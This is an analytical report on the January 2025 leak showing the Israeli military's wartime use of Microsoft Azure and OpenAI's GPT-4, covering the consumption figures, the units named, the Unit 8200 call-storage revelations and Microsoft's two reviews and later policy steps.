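# The January 2025 leak on the Israeli military's use of Microsoft Azure and OpenAI models

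## How Azure and OpenAI's models reached the Israeli military

On 23 January 2025, four news outlets reported that the Israeli military had sharply increased its use of Microsoft's cloud computing and AI services after the Gaza war began. The outlets were the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, the Hebrew-language site Local Call and the American site Drop Site News. The services included OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which Microsoft sells access to through its cloud platform, Azure. The reports relied largely on leaked business files and contributed to a dispute over Microsoft's responsibilities that was still going on in 2026.

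Drop Site News obtained the files first and shared them with the other outlets, which published their own stories the same day. *The Israeli military is one of Microsoft’s top AI customers* (Grim and Ahmed, 2025) describes the files as internal documents about the contracts between Israel's Ministry of Defense (IMOD) and Microsoft Israel. +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* says the leak combined commercial records from the ministry with files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary.

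Files of this kind can show which unit bought which service, but not what an officer then did with it, so the reporters added interviews. +972 and Local Call spoke to seven people in the ministry, the army and the arms industry about the growing reliance on civilian clouds, and to members of Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence and surveillance unit. Their article names none of these people. The Guardian also interviewed sources across the defence and intelligence establishment, according to the trade publication DCD. Microsoft and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) declined to comment to the Guardian.

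### The war and the cloud

On 7 October 2023 the Palestinian militant group Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza, killing about 1,200 people and taking more than 250 hostages. Israel responded with a military campaign that it said would eradicate Hamas. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an Associated Press (AP) investigation by Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), cites health ministry figures showing that more than 50,000 people had died in Gaza and Lebanon by February 2025. The leak appeared eight days after the ceasefire agreement of 15 January 2025.

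Azure is a cloud platform, which means customers use computers in Microsoft's data centres over a network and pay for what they use. It sells storage, processing power and ready-made AI services, such as tools that translate text or transcribe speech. An Israeli security source explained the appeal of the cloud in Responsible Statecraft's *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza*, a repost of an August 2024 investigation by +972 and Local Call. The source said that an extra thousand dollars a month buys ten servers at the press of a button, and a million dollars buys a thousand servers. An army that relies on its own machines has to find and install them, and may wait months or years for its programmers to build a new service.

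Microsoft also offers Azure AI tools in "disconnected containers", packages that a customer can run on its own servers without an internet connection. The tools include transcription, translation, and document and image analysis. Militaries keep their most secret data on air-gapped systems, which have no link to the internet or public networks. Col. Assaf Navot, a former army technology official who now works for an Israeli cloud contractor, told +972 that the challenge was to bring the "brain" of the civilian companies inside those systems. Some of the purchases in the leaked files were for air-gapped systems, so the IDF could use Microsoft's AI on classified data while keeping that data off Microsoft's servers.

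### Microsoft after Project Nimbus

In April 2021 the Israeli government chose Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google for Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion project to provide cloud services to the public sector and the military. *Amazon's AWS and Google big winners* (Orbach, 2021) reported that the two companies had beaten Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, and that Microsoft and Oracle had gone to court to try to delay the announcement. The winners agreed to build data centres in Israel, which would keep the information in the country. Anatoly Kushnir, whose firm Comm-IT helps military units move to the cloud, said this made it easier for sensitive organisations to store information there without fear of foreign courts.

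Microsoft kept selling to the ministry after it lost the Nimbus tender in 2021. According to military and arms-industry sources quoted in Responsible Statecraft, Azure had for years been the main cloud for the ministry and for army units that handle classified information, and many existing systems depended on it. The military can also buy outside Nimbus, through other defence tenders or under older contracts. *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise* (Biesecker, Mednick and Burke, 2025), a fuller version of the AP investigation, describes a three-year, $133 million contract between Microsoft and the ministry that began in 2021. The contract made the ministry Microsoft's second-largest military customer, after the United States. According to the leaked files, Microsoft also worked on projects involving the ministry's "special and complex systems", including sensitive work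 that no other cloud company handles.

Kushnir said the ministry was moving from Azure to Google and Amazon, and that the move sped up during the war. One source said Amazon had underbid Azure to provide a cloud for surveillance data, and a defence source said most new wartime cloud contracts went through Nimbus. Microsoft's growth after October 2023 was therefore part of a wider military move to commercial clouds, and probably not the largest part.

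### From OpenAI to an army unit

The route by which GPT-4 reached the IDF has four links:

- OpenAI licenses its models to Microsoft, which has reportedly invested about $13 billion in the company.
- Microsoft sells access to the models through a service called Azure OpenAI, next to its own translation and speech tools. The customer contracts with Microsoft and needs no agreement with OpenAI.
- IMOD acts as the umbrella customer and oversees the military's overall relationship with Microsoft.
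- Individual units choose what they want, sign their own contracts and pay from their internal budgets.

The last two links come from Grim and Ahmed, who contrast them with ordinary centralised procurement, where one office buys for everybody. Microsoft's later conduct fits their description. In September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled "specified IMOD subscriptions" in a decision that affected a single unit within the ministry. Microsoft could hardly have done that if the whole military had shared one account. The arrangement also makes it hard to add up the ministry's business with Microsoft, and Grim and Ahmed could not work out its full value from the documents they had.

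The IDF began buying GPT-4 in August 2023, two months before the war, +972 Magazine reported from the leaked files. Some second-hand accounts give a different order of events, including DCD, which places the military's access after OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024. The earlier date is better supported because +972 took it from the purchasing records. +972 also compares wartime consumption of GPT-4 with a pre-war level, which could not exist if access had started in 2024.

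AP also concluded, from company documents and data, that the military buys OpenAI's models through Azure. Its data did not identify the models, so the claim about GPT-4 rests on the January leak. An OpenAI spokesperson told the outlets, "OpenAI does not have a partnership with the IDF." That is consistent with the files, since Azure OpenAI customers deal only with Microsoft. OpenAI did not respond to +972's questions about how much it knew of the army's use.

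Microsoft (2025) confirmed in a May statement that the ministry uses Azure and its AI tools, among them translation, along with other Microsoft software and professional support, and called the relationship a standard commercial one. It also disclosed that in the weeks after 7 October it gave the Israeli government help outside the normal contracts. It described this as limited emergency support for rescuing hostages, and said it approved some requests and refused others.

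### Why the military went outside

The fullest official account of the rise in demand came from Col. Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded Mamram, the unit that provides data processing for the whole IDF. She spoke to about 100 people from the military and industry at the "IT for IDF" conference near Tel Aviv on 10 July 2024, and +972 and Local Call obtained a recording.

Dembinsky said that Mamram already ran its own "operational cloud", which she called a "weapons platform", on internal military servers. It had applications for marking bombing targets and watching live drone footage, as well as command and fire-control systems. When the ground invasion of Gaza began in late October 2023, the army added an enormous number of users, which overloaded the internal systems. Mamram switched on every spare server in the army's warehouses and set up another data centre, but this was still not enough.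 The military then decided to "go outside, to the civilian world", where it could buy as much storage and processing as it wanted.

A security source quoted in Responsible Statecraft gave a simpler account of the same events. An intelligence system that many attacks in Gaza relied on suddenly had 30 times more users, "so it just crashed". The army considered moving the system to public cloud servers.

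Besides capacity, the cloud companies offered AI, which Dembinsky called their "most important" advantage. An intelligence source who took part in discussions about the move recalled superiors arguing that the unit had no reason to build its own speech-to-text tools when the companies already had good ones. The army used to delete material it considered useless to make room for more, but after October 2023, Dembinsky said, it set out to keep everything from the fighting.

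Her lecture is good evidence of motive, since she ran the systems that failed and was speaking to a friendly audience. It is much weaker evidence about Microsoft, because her slides showed the logos of Azure, Google Cloud and AWS, and she did not specify which services the army had bought from each company. The army told +972 that it had not moved classified information or attack systems from its internal cloud to the public ones. +972's sources disputed part of this, saying that the Military Intelligence Directorate kept some surveillance data on Amazon's servers.

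### The units and systems in the files

The January 2025 files include some of the details Dembinsky left out, such as the names of customers in the air, ground and naval forces and in military intelligence. The table lists the main customers identified in the three investigations. Further detail on one system comes from Who Profits, a research centre that tracks companies' business in the occupied Palestinian territories.

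| Unit or system | What it does | Microsoft product reported |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200 | Signals intelligence and surveillance | Azure, according to +972 Magazine |
| Unit 81 | Makes surveillance equipment for the intelligence services | Azure cloud services and support, according to the Guardian |
| Sapir | Maintains the Military Intelligence Directorate's computing infrastructure | Azure, according to +972 Magazine |
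| Ofek | Manages the air force's databases of potential targets | Communications and messaging tools, according to the Guardian; Azure services, according to +972 Magazine |
| Matzpen | Develops operational and combat support systems | Azure, according to +972 Magazine |
| Mamram | Central data processing for the IDF | Microsoft services, not specified, according to Grim and Ahmed |
| Rolling Stone | Manages the registry and movement of Palestinians | Azure, according to +972 Magazine; also Office applications and customer-management software, according to Who Profits |

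The air force's Ofek unit maintains a "target bank", a list of possible targets for lethal airstrikes. +972 lists Ofek among the units that use Azure services but doesn't name a service. The Guardian's finding, as DCD relays it, is narrower: the unit used Microsoft's communications and messaging systems, which could carry either operational traffic or routine office messages. Neither report says that the target bank itself is on Microsoft's servers. *Not just Google*, from the Israeli news site Ynet, describes Azure's role in the IDF as covering email and file management as well as support for combat and intelligence.

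Unit 8200 is named in the records, and two sources in the unit confirmed to +972 that its parent body, the Military Intelligence Directorate, had bought Azure storage and AI services for intelligence gathering. Three other sources said the directorate had bought similar services from Amazon.

Rolling Stone is a system that the military's computing and cyber branch operates to collect data on Palestinian residents and monitor their passage through checkpoints. The population registry behind it strongly affects daily life. As Human Rights Watch (2012) explained, Palestinians must appear in the registry to get identity cards and passports, and in the West Bank they have to show those cards at checkpoints to reach schools, jobs and hospitals. The files link Microsoft to the administration of a whole population, a use largely unrelated to the surge in demand after October 2023.

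### Microsoft's engineers

Dozens of military units also paid for Microsoft's "extended engineering services", in which, according to the company's website, its experts "become an integral part" of the customer's team. The Military Intelligence Directorate bought private development meetings and workshops in which Microsoft's experts taught soldiers. Engineering support during the war cost the military millions of dollars.

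An intelligence officer who had held a technological role in Unit 8200 told +972 Magazine about working directly with Azure employees before October 2023 on a system for surveilling Palestinians. The officer said Microsoft's developers were so embedded that they seemed like "people who are already working with the unit". Because the system used so much data, Azure staff came to an army base to discuss whether the unit could build it on Microsoft's cloud.

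This account comes from one unnamed person and describes meetings that explored a possibility, so it does not establish that the finished system ran on Azure. In August 2025, however, the Guardian reported that an IDF unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls there. Microsoft has said that militaries typically use their own software, or software from defence suppliers, for such surveillance and operations, and that it has not created or provided such software to IMOD. Both accounts could be true, because an engineer can help a customer set up storage and processing for a surveillance system without writing the surveillance software.

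According to the files, a highly classified unit in the Prime Minister's Office uses Azure, and Microsoft employees with Israeli security clearances must approve the services and oversee their delivery. Microsoft's 2026 *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* includes a review of how the company oversees clearances in certain countries outside the United States. It does not give a reason for the review, but one plausible concern is that secrecy rules could prevent a cleared employee from telling managers abroad what a customer is building.

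## What the leaked records measured, and what they leave unknown

Most of the figures in the leaked files measure consumption, which is how much of a cloud service a customer uses in a given period. Microsoft meters its services to bill for them, so the figures show how much the military used but not what for.

In February 2025 the Associated Press published more figures from internal Microsoft data. Its reporters also interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army and 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The table gives the main growth figures from both investigations, with the baseline for each.

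| Measure | Change | Baseline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI services, October 2023 | 7 times | September 2023 | +972 Magazine |
| Azure AI services, March 2024 | 64 times | September 2023 | +972 Magazine |
| Microsoft and OpenAI AI services, March 2024 | Nearly 200 times | Around the week before 7 October 2023 | Associated Press |
| GPT-4, since October 2023 | 20 times | Pre-war use, which began in August 2023 | +972 Magazine |
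| Azure storage, monthly average for the first six months of the war | 60% higher | Average for the four months before the war | +972 Magazine |
| Azure storage, April 2024 | More than 155% higher | June 2023 | Grim and Ahmed |
| Data on Microsoft's servers, July 2024 | Doubled, to more than 13.6 petabytes | Around the week before 7 October 2023 | Associated Press |
| Use of Microsoft's computer servers, first two months of the war | Almost two-thirds higher | Start of the war | Associated Press |

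AI use rose sevenfold in October 2023, then about ninefold more by March 2024. The army's overloaded servers may explain the first jump. The second was larger and came later, which suggests that more units began using the tools or that units used them for more tasks.

According to +972 Magazine, translation made up about half of the military's average monthly AI consumption during the first year of the war, and GPT-4 about a quarter. Grim and Ahmed similarly put translation and Azure OpenAI together at almost 75%. The military also bought speech-to-text and automatic document analysis. Much of the growth was therefore in language tools, which have a lot to process in an army that works in Hebrew and intercepts conversations in Arabic.

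### Why the multiples differ

The reported 64-fold and nearly 200-fold increases both describe March 2024, and both can be right because they use different baselines. +972 compared March with the whole of September 2023. The AP used a baseline much closer to the attack, though its wording, "before the week leading up to the Oct. 7 attack", could mean that week or the time just before it.

If the military had used an average of 100 units of AI services a week in September and 6,400 a week in March, its use would have grown 64-fold. If use had dropped to 32 units in the last week before the attack, the March average would be 200 times that week's total. Such a drop is plausible because, when totals are small, one team finishing a project could cause it. That week was also the Jewish holiday of Sukkot, when many Israelis take time off.

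The two investigations also used different records, and may have counted different services or different parts of March. The multiple of 64 is safer to cite because quiet days have less effect on a figure for a full month.

Readers cannot work out the volume of use from either multiple, because +972 and the AP did not publish the starting amount. If the military spent $1,000 on AI services in September 2023, 64 times as much is $64,000. If it spent $100,000, the result is $6.4 million. The baseline for GPT-4 is especially weak, because the army had been buying the model for at most ten weeks when the war began, and its units were probably still trying it out.

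The published figures cannot be combined into a consistent estimate of GPT-4's share of the military's AI use before the war. If total AI use in September 2023 is set at 100 units, use in March 2024 was 6,400. If GPT-4 made up a quarter of that, it accounted for 1,600 units. If 1,600 was 20 times its pre-war level, the pre-war level was 80 units, or 80% of the military's AI use within weeks of the first purchase. Replacing the 64-fold rise with October's sevenfold rise gives about 9%, and using the AP's 200-fold figure gives an impossible 250%.

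The inputs cover different periods. The figure of 64 is for a single month, and the figure of one quarter is an average over the first year of the war. The figure of 20 compares an unspecified stretch of wartime with the short period before it.

### Storage

The only absolute measure of consumption in either investigation is the AP's figure of 13.6 petabytes for the data the military stored on Microsoft's servers. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, and the AP estimated that the total was about 350 times the storage needed for every book in the Library of Congress. The amount had doubled since the attack, so the military must have had about 6.8 petabytes there before the war.

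Both percentages for storage fit a steady climb that began before the war, even though they look far apart. If storage had grown by the same amount each month, from 100 units in June 2023 to 255 in April 2024, it would have averaged about 123 units from June to September and about 201 from October to March. That is an increase of 63%, very close to +972's figure of 60%. The two percentages alone therefore do not show that storage grew faster after 7 October. The evidence for a wartime surge is mainly the AI figures, along with the AP's finding that computing use rose by almost two-thirds in two months.

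Grim and Ahmed treat storage as an important sign of how much AI the military used, because storage usually grows along with other cloud products. The link was loose here, since AI use grew 64-fold while storage less than tripled. They also report that storage peaked just before Israel's May 2024 offensive in Rafah. The timing is suggestive, but the records don't show what the military was storing.

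### Fees, and the "top AI customer" headline

Engineering support is the only service for which the reports give both a quantity and a price. The ministry bought 19,000 hours of it for $10 million between October 2023 and June 2024, according to +972 Magazine. That is about $526 an hour, and roughly the working time of 13 full-time engineers over those nine months, a modest team for an army in which dozens of units bought this kind of help. Grim and Ahmed found that Microsoft gave major discounts to win the military's business, and that further support projects worth $30 million were under consideration in 2024. They did not report how many of those projects went ahead.

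The $10 million leaves out what the military paid for Azure itself. Shehadi (2026), citing documents in *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza war*, reported that the company signed the $125 million contract in 2024. Microsoft did not confirm which services the contract covered. It may have replaced the three-year, $133 million contract from 2021. If the new contract also runs for three years and covers the same services, the total bill hardly changed while AI use multiplied. AI would then have been a tiny part of the bill before the war.

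Drop Site News headlined its story "The Israeli military is one of Microsoft's top AI customers". In the text, Grim and Ahmed make the weaker claim that Israel became one of Microsoft's top 500 global customers after the war began. That appears to refer to all of Israel's business with Microsoft, and they don't rank customers by AI use. The AP found that Microsoft classed the Israeli military as an "S500" client, a label for important customers who get top priority, which may be the source of the number 500. The headline could still be true, but testing it would require AI consumption figures for Microsoft's other large customers, which neither investigation published.

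### What the military used the tools for

The leaked files do not show how any unit used the AI tools. About a third of the purchases were for air-gapped systems, and +972 Magazine argued that this made it more likely that the tools were used for combat and intelligence, not only for logistics or bureaucracy. That inference is reasonable, but armies also isolate networks to protect other secrets, including personnel files. The files also do not show whether GPT-4 ran on air-gapped systems or on systems connected to the internet.

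The AP's records reveal a little more. The military's agreements with Microsoft included at least 635 subscriptions, listed under units, bases or code words, and Microsoft's support team answered about 130 direct requests from the military in the first ten months of the war. One urgent request, sent about two weeks after the attack, came from Glilot, the base that houses Unit 8200. The military asked Microsoft to delay planned maintenance for the rest of the year because downtime could have "a direct impact on life-saving systems". This is good evidence that an intelligence base depended on Azure early in the war. But the request does not identify the systems, and a customer who wants quick help has a reason to stress how much is at risk.

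More specific evidence comes from interviews. +972's two Unit 8200 sources confirmed only that the general purpose was intelligence gathering, but an Israeli intelligence officer who works with the systems gave the AP a more detailed account. The officer said the military uses Azure to compile phone calls, texts and audio messages from mass surveillance, then transcribes and translates them. Officers can then search the text, according to the officer, for example to find people giving each other directions or to locate conversations between two people within a 50-page document.

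The military can check the results against its in-house targeting systems to pinpoint locations. These systems include Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which suggests possible targets, and Lavender, which, according to an intelligence officer who used it, scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. On this account, Microsoft's tools help prepare the material from which Israel's own systems help pick targets.

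The consumption records support the first part of the officer's account, since transcription and translation are among the services the military used most. The link to targeting is based on testimony, including from three intelligence sources who said in +972 Magazine's August 2025 article *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* that Unit 8200's cloud-based store of intelligence had helped the unit plan airstrikes in Gaza.

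### Translation errors and the IDF's reply

One intelligence officer told the AP about targeting mistakes based on faulty machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew. In one case, the software mistranslated an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade, and the person checking the translation missed the error at first. It could have put people who were talking about payments on target lists. The officer happened to be there and noticed it.

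The same investigation describes a different kind of error, involving a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic that was attached to several people's profiles. The spreadsheet was an exam list naming at least 1,000 high school students. An officer said it was the only incriminating evidence in those profiles, and that the military could have wrongly flagged the people concerned if he had not intervened.

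Both stories are about near misses, and the AP did not identify the software that made either error. It also pointed out that Whisper, OpenAI's transcription and translation model, can make up text. The AP's data did not show whether the military used Whisper, so this weakness is not evidence of a failure in Gaza.

The IDF declined to answer the AP's detailed questions about commercial AI products, but it defended its use of AI in general. It said that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any translated phone conversation used to identify a target, and that analysts and high-ranking officers independently examine possible targets together. It also said that AI tools make intelligence work more accurate and produce more targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy", and that they had often helped it minimise civilian casualties.

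*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024, updated October 2026) describes the military's procedures more fully. An analyst must identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an assessment of the expected military advantage and harm to civilians. Habsora and Lavender may not be the sole basis for choosing a target. The IDF argues that both tools reduce errors by helping analysts find relevant information.

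The article describes these rules but gives no error rates to show how well they work. It also covers only Israel's in-house tools and does not mention Microsoft, OpenAI or machine translation. In the "payment" case, the human check was in place and nearly failed. Human Rights Watch (2024) disputes the claim of accuracy more directly. It found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Because that finding is about the military's tools, it does not show that a Microsoft product was at fault.

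Speed also matters because careful checking takes time. Tal Mimran, a former reserve legal officer for the Israeli military, told the AP that a team of up to 20 people used to need a day or more to review and approve a single airstrike. He said that with AI systems, the military approves hundreds a week. An intelligence officer worried that young colleagues under pressure to find targets quickly would jump to conclusions.

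### Linking a product to a strike

An airstrike in southern Lebanon in November 2023 shows how hard it is to trace a death to software. It hit a car in which Hoda Hijazi was fleeing with her family, killing her mother and her three daughters, aged 10, 12 and 14. A source with knowledge of the strike confirmed to the AP that it was a mistake. An Israeli intelligence officer said AI had helped pinpoint all targets in the past three years, and had probably pinpointed a residence in this case. People would then have decided to strike, and the error could have happened at any stage. The military denied using AI during the strike itself but would not say whether AI had helped select the target.

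Even a clear answer to that question would not have identified a Microsoft or OpenAI product. An investigator who wanted to make that link would need several kinds of evidence:

- the target file for the strike, with the calls, messages or images that led the military to the target;
- processing logs showing that a particular Azure or OpenAI service transcribed, translated or searched one of those items before the strike;
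- records or testimony showing that the output influenced the analyst or the commander, which it might not have done if an Arabic speaker had listened to the original call;
- the original recording or text, if the claim is that the software made an error, since people can also make a bad decision from a correct translation.

The military holds most of this evidence. Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, but also said it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers. According to Microsoft's 2026 summary, its later investigation relied on its own business data and never accessed the ministry's content. Any detailed logs from tools on air-gapped systems would be on the military's own machines.

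## How Microsoft and OpenAI responded, and how Microsoft's reviews worked

OpenAI responded to the January 2025 leak with a single sentence denying any partnership with the IDF. Because the IDF bought GPT-4 from Microsoft, OpenAI could deny a partnership without denying that the IDF used its models. OpenAI did not say whether its own rules applied to the sale.

### OpenAI's rules on military use

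When the IDF began buying GPT-4 in August 2023, OpenAI's usage policy still banned "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI removed the ban on 10 January 2024. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that OpenAI did not announce the change, which was part of a rewrite that the company said would make the page clearer.

OpenAI kept a narrower set of limits. Customers still could not use its service "to harm yourself or others", for example by developing or using weapons. A spokesperson, Niko Felix, told The Intercept that militaries, too, could not use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or breach the security of computer systems. Felix would not say whether the rule against harm covered all military use.

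OpenAI said it made the change because it wanted to work on some national security projects, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A spokesperson told the technology site Verdict that it had not been clear whether the old ban on "military" uses covered such work. In October 2024 OpenAI went further and said it would consider cooperating with security agencies in the United States and "allied countries", according to +972 Magazine. Google similarly loosened its policy in February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported.

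Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that a rule about weapons leaves room to support the rest of a military operation. For example, a tool that translates intercepted calls is not a weapon, but an analyst may use its output to choose a target. The policy's wording doesn't make clear whether that counts as harming others.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's earlier ban on military use ever applied to the IDF. Microsoft says its own terms of service govern the defense ministry's use of its technology, and does not mention OpenAI's. If the ban did not cover Azure customers, lifting it in January 2024 made little difference to the IDF's access. If it did, the army spent about five months buying an OpenAI model while OpenAI prohibited military use.

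### Microsoft's first review

Microsoft did not comment when the leak came out. It first gave a public account in an unsigned blog post on 15 May 2025, after months of press reports and employee protests. The AP, in a story carried by Fortune, said the post appeared to be the company's first public acknowledgement of its deep involvement in the war.

Microsoft said in the post that it had conducted an internal review and hired an unnamed outside firm to gather more facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the terms of service or the AI Code of Conduct.

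Those terms are Microsoft's main means of control over a customer. Microsoft said in May that they require customers to keep human oversight and access controls, and forbid them from using its cloud or AI in any manner that "inflicts harm on individuals or organizations". Read literally, that would stop any army from using Azure in combat. Microsoft sells to several militaries, so it presumably reads the rule more narrowly, perhaps as a ban on unlawful harm. It did not explain its interpretation in May, so it is hard to know what the reviewers would have counted as a breach.

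Microsoft also acknowledged that it cannot see how its software is used on customers' own servers or what the ministry does on clouds run by other companies. It later added that it does not open customers' content in this kind of investigation. The table shows where evidence of misuse could be and whether Microsoft's reviewers could examine it.

| Possible evidence | Could the reviewers examine it? |
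|---|---|
| Financial records and figures on consumption | Yes |
| Internal documents, emails and staff interviews | Yes |
| Files the ministry stored on Azure | Microsoft hosted them but chose not to open them |
| Microsoft software on the ministry's own servers | No |
| The ministry's work on other companies' clouds | No |
| Target files and records of strikes | No, the military holds them |

A finding of "no evidence" is more reassuring if the review was likely to find any misuse that existed. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a customer has broken the terms. If the review would catch 90% of breaches, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 9%. If it would catch only 20%, the chance falls to about 44%. These numbers are invented, but Microsoft's first review was probably closer to the second case, at least for detecting harm. The most direct evidence of harm would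 be in the last four rows of the table.

### The phone-call investigation

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure. They drew on interviews with 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and on internal Microsoft documents that the Guardian had obtained.

+972 Magazine traced the project to a meeting at Microsoft's headquarters in late 2021. Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, won the support of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for a separate, customised area within Azure. The system started operating in 2022, according to extracts from the Guardian's story published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

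Azure let the unit keep the calls of millions of people, while its internal servers had room only for those of tens of thousands it regarded as suspects. Several Israeli sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour", and some said the project had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks. An intelligence officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army lacked a good enough reason to arrest someone, it looked for one in the archive.

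The documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The reporters said this was equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, but they could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, so the figure is a conversion and not a count of recordings.

Accounts differ on how much Microsoft knew. One intelligence source said that executives at its Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed what the unit was storing, since the unit told them that it had run out of space and that the files were audio. Microsoft said that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes, and that the company had never been aware of the surveillance of civilians. The documents describe much more than a security test, including daily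 contact between the two sides' staff and a plan to move up to 70% of the unit's data to Azure. But the summaries of the 2021 meeting do not mention Palestinians, so they are better evidence that senior executives knew of a large intelligence archive than that they knew what was in it.

### The Covington review

On 15 August 2025 Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from a consulting firm. Microsoft said the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations", and that its standard terms prohibited the use of Azure that the newspaper described. It promised to publish the factual findings when the review was complete.

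The investigators worked from Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. By 25 September they had found evidence that supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. This is hard to reconcile with the IDF's statement to +972 Magazine in August that Microsoft was not helping it to store or process data and never had.

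The same day, Smith announced that Microsoft had cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. He did not say that the unit had broken the terms of service, but Microsoft told Israeli officials privately that the unit had, according to sources quoted in a Guardian story excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

The decision showed that Microsoft could enforce its terms against the Israeli military, but it came 50 days after the Guardian's report. Microsoft later said, citing press coverage, that the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud. Closing a subscription ends Microsoft's part in a surveillance system but may not end the surveillance. It also has less effect on software that already runs on a disconnected server, at least until the licence expires.

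### Why the second review found more

Microsoft had most of the relevant records before its first review. The meeting with Sariel took place in 2021, and the documents describing the project's commercial value date from 2023. In May 2025 the company reported no breach, but four months later it cut off an Israeli military unit based on evidence in its own files.

This was partly because the investigators now knew what to look for. A large storage bill in the Netherlands looks unremarkable by itself, since many customers keep data there, but it means more to someone who has just read that a particular intelligence unit has been storing large numbers of phone calls there since 2022. Smith thanked the Guardian for this reason, saying that its sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments.

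The new allegation was also easier to test. To show that Azure had harmed someone in Gaza, the first reviewers would have needed to connect a Microsoft service to a military decision, and they could not get the evidence for that. Microsoft treats mass surveillance of civilians as a breach regardless of what the customer does with the recordings, so consumption figures and internal messages can support the new allegation without evidence about a strike.

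Staff may also have held back information. In May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the general manager of Microsoft Israel, was leaving, but gave no reason, according to QOSHE's *Microsoft Israel head ousted reportedly over IDF’s controversial use of cloud tech* (2026). Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* linked his departure to global management's investigation into the subsidiary's work with the ministry. Arab News' *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over spy probe* (2026) cites a Guardian report that he was leaving after an inquiry ordered from the United States.

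Sources cited in Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties* said the inquiry examined whether employees in Israel had fully informed the company's leaders about how Unit 8200 was using Azure. If they had not, a first review that relied on staff interviews could easily have missed the project. Microsoft has not published a finding on this, and Haimovich's departure after the investigation does not prove that he misled anyone.

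### The June 2026 summary

Microsoft published its final account in early June 2026, and Edelson (2026) reported on it in Hebrew for Ynet on 7 June. Microsoft said that Covington had finished its work and that its factual findings were the same as in September 2025. It also said it had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms.

Covington had gone on to suggest improvements to Microsoft's processes. The company set out five steps, which combine those suggestions with its own ideas:

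- strengthen the human rights checks it makes before signing contracts related to national security;
- review how it oversees employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States;
- revisit its acceptable use and national security policies periodically, and reassess how they apply when a project changes or a conflict begins;
- give employees more guidance on what customers may do with its products, and on when to raise questions;
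- give employees more ways to report concerns, including a channel called Trusted Technology Review that accepts anonymous reports.

The third step addresses a weakness that the leaked files exposed. In a check before signing in 2021, Microsoft could not have anticipated a war in 2023 or the surge in AI use that followed. The last two steps could help if the problem was that people in one office knew things their superiors did not. None of the five steps changes what Microsoft can see on its customers' systems, so it will still depend on business records, employees and outsiders to discover misuse.

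### The argument over the reviews

Microsoft's first defence is customer privacy. Hospitals, banks and governments store confidential files on Azure because they trust the company not to read them, and they would trust it less if a newspaper report were enough to make it look at those files. Microsoft also says it holds the ministry to the same conditions as other customers. When it received precise allegations, it investigated them and then withdrew services from a military customer during a war.

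This is a good argument against opening files, but Microsoft could check on customers in other ways. It could ask for a written account of a project before approving unusual amounts of storage, or make continued service depend on an outside audit. It asked the ministry for information after suspending the services, and it could ask earlier when an intelligence unit wants to store a large archive.

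Rights groups object mainly to how little Microsoft examined and disclosed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and three other organisations sent the company seven questions in September 2025. They asked whether it would publish the findings in full, including which entities and services it had reviewed, and how it would provide a remedy to Palestinians harmed by any contribution it had made to abuses.

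They also said that the law firm conducting the new review had carried out the earlier one, and asked how Microsoft had ensured that the new one was thorough. Microsoft's public statements do not confirm that the same firm did both. Its 2026 summary says that an outside law firm took part in the first review but does not name it. If the groups are right, Covington was in effect checking its own work, and the new review reached a different result because it had better leads and addressed a different question, not because Microsoft hired better investigators.

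The criticism about disclosure is well founded. In August 2025 Microsoft promised to share the review's factual findings, but the 2026 summary describes them in a few sentences. It omits the amount of data involved, the AI services the unit used and which Microsoft employees knew about the project. Customer confidentiality could justify leaving out some technical details, but it is a weaker reason for withholding information about the company's own staff.

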